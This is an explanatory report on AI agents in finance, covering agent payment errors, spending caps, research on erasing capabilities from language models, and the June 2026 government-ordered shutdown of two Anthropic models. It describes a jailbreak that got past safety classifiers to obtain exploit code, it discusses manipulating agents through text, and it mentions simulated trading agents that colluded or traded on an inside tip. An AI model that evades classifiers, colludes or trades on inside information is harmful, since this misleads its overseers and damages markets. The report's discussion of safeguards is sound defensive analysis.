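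Other contests had similar results. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. When several models compete, at least one will often make money by luck alone.

A high return over a longer period can also mislead people about a model's skill at picking stocks. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes how Tsinghua University researchers tested ten models on past Chinese share prices with the companies' identities hidden. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85% while the index gained 37%. But after the researchers subtracted gains that came from the general types of share each model held, only Claude Opus 4.7 had any gain left from picking individual stocks, and it was 0.2%.

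Public trials may understate what private firms can do, since hedge funds have better data and reason to keep a working strategy secret. The models in the contests also date from 2025. In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading.

### A $441,000 gift and other losses

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 in tokens and instead sent 53 million tokens with a market value of about $441,000. It was giving small amounts to people who asked on the social network X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had launched the agent days earlier with $50,000 and an instruction to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers had created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet.

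Pash later explained that the agent's software had crashed before saving information about its wallet. After a restart, the agent still bought tokens to give away but had no record of the 52 million it already owned. It bought a few more, checked its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

The blockchain's public record shows the transfer, but the explanation for it comes from Pash. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the token's price rose afterwards. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary and adds no independent confirmation. The loss is hard to value because the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000 and the agent had received nearly all of them free.

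If Pash's account is right, both the agent and its operator made mistakes. The agent should have compared its balance before and after the purchase. Pash had not made sure that the agent's memory would survive a crash, and no limit blocked a transfer about 1,400 times too large. The stranger may have lied about an uncle who needed medical treatment, but asked for only a few hundred dollars. *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, a blog post by the blockchain company Edge & Node, says the published review ruled out a deliberate attempt to feed the agent hidden instructions.

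Another cryptocurrency agent, aixbt, lost about $100,000 to outsiders in 2025. Its account said that someone had "baited" it into paying, but Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that its team blamed an intruder who had broken into the control dashboard. If the team is right, a more careful model would not have prevented the loss. To manipulate the agent itself, an attacker would have to give it text that it mistakes for a legitimate instruction. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, argue that an agent should follow its rules even when a user tries to manipulate it.

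There is no confirmed public case of an AI agent causing a large loss at a bank or fund. Jane Street, a trading firm, lost $15 billion in July 2026, but The Business Times' *Jane Street's US$15 billion loss prompts Fed, BoE scrutiny* links the loss to trouble at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invested in AI companies, and doesn't attribute it to an AI agent. American banks found customers' AI agents in their accounts that autumn, but the agents weren't draining money, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring, because a firm may not disclose a loss or may record it as ordinary bad trading.

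### Who can reverse a payment

Lobstar Wilde noticed its mistake but couldn't get the tokens back. With other payment methods, someone may be able to cancel or refund the transaction. The table shows what usually applies in the United States.

| Transaction | Who can cancel or refund it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The seller, or the card issuer after a dispute | Often up to 120 days under card networks' rules |
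| Bank wire | The sender's bank before the receiving bank accepts it; afterwards, usually only with the recipient's agreement | Often minutes or hours |
| Stock exchange trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | The firm must usually ask within 30 minutes |
| Blockchain transfer | Normally nobody after the network confirms it; for some tokens, the issuer can intervene | Seconds to minutes before confirmation |

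These rights mostly cover fraud, goods that never arrive and obvious pricing errors, so they may not help someone whose own agent bought the wrong thing at a normal price. According to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026), the retailer Target now treats agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, and Citi holds customers responsible for agents they let into their accounts. Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation* (2026) describes a refund as very unlikely once a customer has given an agent access. Black Enterprise notes that federal law may still protect customers against some unauthorised transfers, regardless of a bank's terms.

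Blockchain transfers can sometimes be reversed in practice. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a token issuer that destroyed about $2.4 million in stolen tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to the victim. In another case, a freeze left the attacker another route for moving the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. Both cases involved theft, and an issuer may be less willing to step in when an agent has made an unwise gift.

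If nobody can reverse the payment, the agent's owner has to seek compensation. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of an agent's trades with the customer, according to Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. The American scheme that protects customers when a broker fails doesn't cover bad trades. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. A firm paying $1,000 a month could therefore usually recover at most $12,000.

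Under one proposal, the company that provides an agent would promise that the agent will follow certain rules, and would set aside money for breaches. Software would check a record of the agent's actions, and the customer would receive a fixed sum if it found a breach. In tests, the software found a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% after the researchers changed what the agents recorded, with false alarms in about 7%. The fixed sum might still be much smaller than the loss.

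### How much a spending cap can save

Limits inside a wallet or account block a payment that breaks a rule before the money leaves, much as a broker's hard limits block orders. They can cap each payment and the daily total, and restrict payments to approved recipients. An expiring key is a digital credential that stops working at a set time, so an agent its owner has forgotten can't keep spending. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls this approach "bounded autonomy" and argues that it is meant to increase what people can safely delegate.

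Under these limits, the most an agent can pay out in a day is the smallest of three amounts:

- the per-payment cap times the number of payments it can make
- the daily cap
- the money available.

A $100 cap on each payment does little by itself. An agent that pays every ten seconds makes 8,640 payments a day, so it could spend $864,000 if the wallet held that much. A daily cap of $1,000 prevents this, but if the count resets at midnight, the agent could spend $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after, so the cap should cover any 24-hour period. If the agent's key also expires after seven days, the agent can spend at most $7,000 before its owner has to renew the key.

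A $500 cap on each transfer would have allowed the agent Lobstar Wilde's intended gift of about $300 and blocked the mistaken one, provided the wallet could price an obscure token. A cap on the number of tokens would not need a price, and it could have been set anywhere between the roughly 38,000 tokens the agent meant to send and the 53 million it sent. A list of approved recipients would also have blocked the transfer, but it would have prevented the agent from making any gifts to strangers.

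Some customers can already use caps of this kind. Coinbase lets them give an agent a separate account with limits on its capital, the assets it can trade and the size of each trade, Boston 25 News reports. Robinhood also uses a separately funded account, but Webull's agent connection works on the customer's main account. A customer who gives an agent their bank password may let it do everything they can do themselves. Several banks, including Citigroup and Bank of America, have responded by blocking outside agents, according to The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Others want to let agents view an account but not move money.

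Small wrong payments can still get through. An agent that buys 200 useless data reports a day at $5 each can stay within its per-payment and daily limits and waste $30,000 in 30 days. A list of approved recipients won't stop it from paying a real supplier twice, and requiring a person to approve large payments won't catch small ones. If ten agents can each spend $1,000 a day, together they can lose $10,000 a day.

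Payment caps do even less to limit losses on trades that are already open. If bitcoin had fallen 3.8% too fast for Claude's stop-loss to work, the exchange would have closed the position at a loss of about $2,500 without the agent sending another order. A $1,000 daily cap on payments would not have prevented that, and it might have stopped the agent from adding collateral to keep the position open. Limiting total open positions to $20,000 would have helped more, because the same fall would then have cost about $750.

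## Erasing a capability from a trained model

If an agent is restrained only by a cap on payments or positions, it can cause the same harm again as soon as somebody lifts the cap. Erasing the skill from the model would solve that problem, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably for one skill in a large trained model. Most current methods only suppress the skill, and a modest amount of further training can bring much of it back. Developers come closer to removing a skill when they keep the relevant material out of training, or when they train a new model to copy a suppressed one. Both approaches require repeating much or all of the training, and the evidence for them comes from fairly small models.

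### Why a skill has no single location

Unlike Knight's trading software, a language model has no separate code for each skill that an engineer could delete. It uses millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to calculate the probability of every possible next word in a text. Training adjusts nearly all of them a little after each batch of text, whatever the text is about. The parameters that help the model finish a sentence about futures therefore also help with sentences about bonds, percentages or football scores.

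A developer can place a skill in a chosen part of a network, but only by arranging this before training starts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. Only the reserved part learned from articles labelled as biology. The researchers switched that part off while training on some of the other articles. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

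The model then needed 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing capabilities from trained models, needed 13 million. Reserving the space also took 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The model had only 254 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google that a firm could run itself.

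### The unlearning objective

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the skill. In its simplest form, it is further training that adjusts the parameters to minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters. L_keep is the loss, or average error, on texts that show the skills the model should keep, and L_forget is the loss on texts that show the skill to erase. The loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so it is 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 4.6 for 1%. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much forgetting counts compared with keeping. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to get better on the first set of texts and worse on the second.

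λ must be large enough to remove the skill, but too large a value can wreck the model because L_forget has no upper limit. Suppose both losses start at 2, and some change to the parameters would raise L_forget to 5 and L_keep to 2.5. The rise in L_keep would be a serious loss of general ability, since the model would typically give the correct word about 40% less probability than before. With λ = 1, the total falls from 0 to −2.5, so the change counts as an improvement. With λ = 0.1, the total rises from 1.8 to 2.0, so the change counts as a worsening.

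In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this objective with λ = 1, along with two methods that avoid the unlimited term. The first trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability when it processes unwanted material. The second, RMU, changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It pushes them in a random direction for unwanted material and holds them steady for everything else.

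### Low scores and hidden damage

A skill has been removed only if the model does not show it when tested and a small amount of further training does not bring it back.

An early unlearning method did well on the first test. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions. The team then applied a forerunner of RMU to two open-weight models (7 billion and 34 billion parameters).

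| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B before unlearning | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The general scores don't show some of the damage to knowledge close to the target. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and security staff need. Li and colleagues suggested that a provider could give the public the treated model and give approved specialists the original, which would restrict the capability rather than remove it.

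In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured this damage more closely. They compared 12 unlearning methods on four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, testing separately the target, neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep, and unrelated text. They measured fluency by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the target texts and by about 100 on the neighbouring ones, but left it unchanged on unrelated text. An evaluation that checked only the target and unrelated text would have missed the harm to neighbouring knowledge. Three of the other methods barely changed this model.

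A low test score doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) cut Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the level of guessing, without changing any parameters. It redirects the activations while the model runs, so anyone who controls the software can turn it off and restore the original model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that some models showed more of the supposedly erased knowledge as a conversation continued, and concluded that single-question tests may overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

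### How much comes back

To test whether removal lasts, researchers train the treated model on material like what it was supposed to forget and measure how much of the skill returns. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that an established method lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score to 26%, but brief further training raised it to 51%. In a second test, which used 60 training examples, the score reached 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With a newer method, the score was 26% after the first test and 36% after the second.

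This is progress, but the researchers showed only that the erasure resists the retraining they tried. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists how to guarantee forgetting among the field's unsolved problems.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain why skills return so easily. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because its parameters had kept much of the skill.

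A blank model trained to copy the same outputs, a method called distillation, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A developer who wants to remove a skill doesn't usually have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the skill by ordinary unlearning and then distilled the resulting model into a blank one. The new model copied that model's behaviour but picked up much less of the hidden skill.

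Training a blank model is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed one:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random numbers

α (alpha), from 0 to 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β (beta) sets the size of the random numbers. A higher α removes more of the skill but also does more damage that must be repaired. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted material, and it used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

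Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried a milder version, with α at 0.25, on Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 2 billion. Dangerous knowledge returned more slowly, but the general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A large developer could use more, which might reduce the loss of general ability, but the researchers didn't test that.

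### Keeping the material out of training

If removing a skill is so hard, a developer may do better not to teach it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from the final phase. Even their two-stage filter, which adds a second AI model to check documents, used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

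The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on unrelated text, which a firm might do to adapt a model to its own documents, didn't undo the effect of the filtering. The same kind of training quickly undid a leading safeguard that the team had added after training.

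O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training material, because the WMDP questions and texts alone cost over $200,000 to produce. Collecting it would be much easier in finance, where market data and books about trading are plentiful.

Filtering also throws away useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, only 44% of the documents that O'Brien's classifier flagged were on the target subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering individual words and phrases wastes less. They tried to remove medicine but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model was so poor at medicine that an unfiltered one could match it with about one 7,000th of the training computation. When they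 removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one 30th. Performance in biology dropped slightly. Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger ones, but Rathi and Radford say that a capability already in a trained model is "extremely hard to remove".

Even a model that never learned something can use it if it is given the information later. O'Brien's filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that, for this reason, even perfect unlearning can't control what a model does. The problem is worse for agents because they search the web, read documents and keep notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing the model alone can't show that something has been removed from a system with outside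 memory and later updates. A firm would have to test the whole agent, with its tools and files.

### What would a trading model have to forget?

Suppose a bank wants a model that cannot manipulate a market. It first has to collect examples of what the model should forget, such as spoofing. A spoofer who wants to buy shares cheaply places a large order to sell, which makes other traders expect a fall and lower their prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the sell order. But honest dealers also place and cancel orders all day as prices move. Spoofing is illegal because the trader meant to cancel from the start, and that intention doesn't appear in the order itself.

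Other kinds of manipulation have the same problem:

| Manipulation | Skill it needs | Legitimate use of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: placing orders in order to cancel them | Predicting how traders react to a large order | Updating a dealer's prices; spotting spoofers |
| Marking the close: trading late in the day to shift the closing price | Estimating how far a trade moves the price | Hedging a portfolio without disturbing the market |
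| Pump and dump: talking up a share, then selling it | Writing persuasively about a company; timing a sale | Writing research; investigating fraud |
| Wash trading: trading with oneself to fake demand | Matching purchases and sales across accounts | Checking whether linked accounts are trading together |

Because of this overlap, no value of λ lets the simple unlearning objective remove knowledge for one use and keep it for another. For example, an explanation of how large orders move prices could belong in both sets of texts, because a hedger and a spoofer both need it. If the sets are the same size and λ is 1, the objective adds the loss on the explanation once and subtracts it once, so the explanation has no effect on training. If λ is 2, training pushes the model to forget the explanation, and the bank's hedging gets worse. If λ is 0.5, the model keeps the explanation and so keeps what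 a spoofer needs.

The bank could use a narrower set, such as manuals for manipulators and court records of past cases. But a compliance team would want its own model to know that material, so the bank would need a second model for detection. The trading model might also work out the forbidden tactics from its general knowledge of markets. Filtering text would not stop an agent that learns from the results of its trades. The simulated traders that Dou and colleagues studied had read nothing, yet they learned to collude from their profits and losses.

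O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without special knowledge. They used an existing set of test questions as their target, so they did not have to define harmful knowledge themselves. Manipulation has no equally clear target. It is closer to a tendency, because it consists largely of ordinary trading skills used dishonestly. The simulated trader Alpha needed only the ability to buy shares to act on its inside tip. The kind of honesty training that reduced such trades in Onyame and colleagues' simulations is therefore more promising here than erasing knowledge, but it leaves the ability in place.

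Arithmetic is easier to define, and Lee and colleagues tried to remove part of it. They made small models forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With the best of their ordinary unlearning methods, a model still got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right, but only 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. A model like that could not calculate value at risk on its own, but an agent built on it could if it had a calculator to do the multiplication and division.

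No published study appears to have tried to remove a trading skill, such as hedging or manipulation, from a language model. The closest is Merchant and Levy's *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), which deals with financial facts. Investors often test a strategy on past data, but a model that has read about a merger may remember it when it is supposed to be predicting it. Merchant and Levy made Gemma 3 27B behave as if it had forgotten such deals. They trained one small model on the facts to forget and another on material to keep, and used both to adjust the score that the large model gave each possible next word:

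adjusted score = original score + strength × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

If the "forget" model gives a company's name a much higher score than the "keep" model does, the method lowers the chance that the large model outputs that name. With this adjustment, the large model named far fewer of the deals it had memorised, with almost no loss in general knowledge. In another test, the method changed which airline shares the model picked by reducing the influence of the companies' older results. This is useful for testing investment strategies more fairly, but the large model's parameters stay the same, so a firm could switch the adjustment off at any time. The method was also not aimed at removing the model's skill at analysing mergers.

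### Orders to destroy a whole model

Regulators have ordered companies to delete entire models. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. It also had to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly with users' photos or videos.

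The 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned a weight-loss app that had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the information, destroy any algorithms built from it and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

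These orders are much simpler to carry out than unlearning. The company must identify which models used the data and delete every copy. It doesn't need to know where in a model the information is stored, choose a value for λ or show that further training won't bring a skill back. A regulator can check the company's records of its data, models and backups, which is easier than proving that a working model has lost one ability.

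Deleting a model also removes everything else it could do. That may be acceptable for a model that only recognises faces. A bank that deleted a general-purpose model because of its trading would also lose its help with fraud checks, customer letters and software. If the bank rented the model, it could only stop using it, since the provider would still have the parameters.

Deletion also doesn't stop a company from building the capability again. Everalbum could have trained a new face recognition model on photos it had permission to use. To address this in Rite Aid's case, the FTC also banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. A similar order against a trading firm would have to cover both the model that caused the harm and any replacements. It would also work only while someone could trace every copy, which is impossible once a developer has published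 a model for anyone to download.

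## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic cut off all customers' access to its two newest hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order from the US government. Fable 5 had been generally available for three days. It returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The shutdown stopped people from using the models but did not remove any of the models' capabilities.

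### One model, two products

Anthropic sold the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and went to everyone else.

Fable 5's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the classifiers pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer. In its launch post, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

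Fable 5 therefore still had the hacking skill, and Anthropic had only restricted its use. Erasing the skill would have been unreliable, for the same reasons that make unlearning hard, and would probably have made the model worse at repairing software. A restriction is also easier to adjust. For example, Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on.

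The weakness of this approach is that anyone who jailbreaks the model, meaning gets past the classifiers, can use the full skill. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would expose only low-risk tasks. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

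### Three days on sale

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. in Washington | The government's order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

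The order barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off Americans too.

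According to the National Law Review, this was the first known case of the United States using export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country. The rule also applies to software that sends requests to the model, including AI agents. A bank in New York whose agent served staff of several nationalities would have had to identify the person behind each request.

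### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Most of the public detail about the reason comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter cited national security without giving specifics.

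Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It says the government issued the order after learning of the researchers' report. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

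Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The tests are good evidence that Amazon's technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what another technique might unlock. The full Mythos skill was behind the classifiers, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. A government could reasonably treat one breach as a warning of worse ones, but the US government did not publicly make that argument. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment"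 with American interests.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the export licence requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) lists three conditions that Anthropic accepted in return. The company had to look for and fix security risks in its models, coordinate with the government on safety standards and release procedures, and report malicious activity immediately. Anthropic describes its side of the arrangement as commitments, including one to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

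Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might prevent another sudden shutdown over a minor finding, provided governments agree to use it.

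### Why Mythos worried bank supervisors

Banks depend on large amounts of old, connected software, and a model that quickly finds unknown weaknesses helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic reported that a Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The consultancy Capco notes in *The ECB and ESRB's wake-up call* that nobody has independently verified the figure. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde said in October that the latest models could complete all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack, which models from late 2025 could only partly complete.

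The speed of an attack matters as much as the skill behind it. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which Lagarde chairs, has warned that the time between the first use of a weakness and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. A bank that needs 14 days to test and install a fix would have a week to spare if mass attacks began after three weeks, but would be exposed for almost all of that time if they began after six hours.

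Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in June that Mythos-class AI "can be used to destroy the financial system". The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) quotes her and reports that the ECB had tested how 109 banks would handle a severe cyberattack. The banks had dealt with most of the weaknesses the test found. Lagarde planned to write to their chief executives to make sure the banks were ready for attacks that use AI.

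Banks also wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. No customer could use Mythos 5 from 12 to 26 June, and American organisations then got it back first. In her speech of 1 October, Lagarde said that access was still limited to organisations vetted by the US government (Bentzien 2026, *EZB/Lagarde*). This restriction helps a European bank if it stops attackers from using such a model to find the bank's weaknesses, but it leaves the bank worse off if attackers get a similar model elsewhere, because the bank still can't use Mythos to defend itself.

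The ESRB addressed both dangers in its formal warning of 7 July. It asked supervisors to address AI-assisted attacks and the EU to build more of its own expertise and "strategic autonomy", according to Roux (2026), in *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*.

### What changes when a substitute takes over

Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI by October, but few financial firms can have relied on Fable 5 after three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. According to the launch post, the trading firm IMC had tried Fable 5 on trading analysis, and the payments company Stripe had used it to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day. Stripe said the change would have taken a team more than two months.

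On 12 June any work of this kind had to stop or move to another model. No bank or fund appears to have reported losing an important service, and Lagarde said the episode caused no visible disruption to the financial system. This is weak evidence that shutting down a longer-established model would go as smoothly, because firms would have had time to build that model into their daily work.

In risk management, sending requests to another model changes a process that the bank has already validated, even though the switch may take an engineer only a few minutes. To validate a model, a bank tests it on past cases, measures how often it is wrong, and sets thresholds and staffing to match. Suppose a bank uses a model to read 10,000 loan files a month and flag borrowers who may be in trouble, and 200 of the borrowers are. The error rates below are invented.

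| | Validated model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled borrowers it flags | 95% | 88% |
| Sound borrowers it flags by mistake | 4% | 7% |
| Troubled borrowers it misses | 10 | 24 |
| Files that staff have to read | 582 | 862 |

If the bank's staff can read 600 files a month, they can keep up with the first model but leave 262 files unread with the second. If they choose files at random, about 53 of the unread ones belong to troubled borrowers. The bank then overlooks about 77 troubled borrowers instead of 10, although the substitute seemed only slightly worse.

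The National Law Review advises firms to check their validation procedures, customer commitments, data rules and any regulations for their sector before switching models. A full validation could easily take longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted. A bank that had not tested a substitute in advance would have had to run an unvalidated model, read the files by hand or suspend the process.

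After Fable 5 returned, the new classifier sent more routine coding requests to Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have had to test it again in July, even though the product had the same name. It would also have needed to record which model produced each answer, so that it could tell whether a rise in errors came from Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### Why losing access is itself a danger

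In the same October speech, Lagarde described a future in which nearly every financial institution depends on a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its systems. Losing access to those models could then be a massive threat to financial stability.

Withdrawing a model affects all its customers at once, whereas separate firms' own software rarely fails at the same moment. In the earlier example, one hedging fund needed to sell 454 futures contracts after volatility rose. If 20 such funds rented the same model and the provider withdrew it that morning, they would together lack about $2.3 billion of the hedges they needed. If they all then switched to the same substitute, they would also share its mistakes.

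In June, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Switching to another American supplier would not necessarily have solved the problem for a European firm, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

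Lagarde took the argument further in Vienna in September. She expected AI to be clearing payments at banks within a few years, and said the threat of withdrawing it could then become leverage in talks about tariffs or digital taxes. Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*, a repost of a newspaper report, quotes her as saying the threat "loses its force" if Europe has models that are good enough for most tasks and run in its own data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde* that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe has 5%.

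Her proposal would protect European banks from a decision made in Washington, but it wouldn't end their dependence on a shared supplier. If most of them moved to one European model, a fault or a court order could stop them all at once. The article in the Solicitors Journal (2026) also expresses doubt that the EU can build a thriving AI industry through laws and subsidies this late.

### Exit plans under European law

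Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and most other financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. Article 28 requires an exit plan for each outside service that supports a critical or important function, broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, operations or legal compliance. This rule would probably cover a hosted model that approves loans but not one that drafts meeting notes.

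The firm must be able to leave the supplier without interrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving its clients worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It also needs emergency measures in case the supplier fails before an orderly move is possible.

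The loan-reading bank might name in its plan a second model that it has already validated, and keep its instructions, test cases and records outside the first provider's systems. Once or twice a year, it could run a day's files through the second model and check whether staff could handle the extra alerts.

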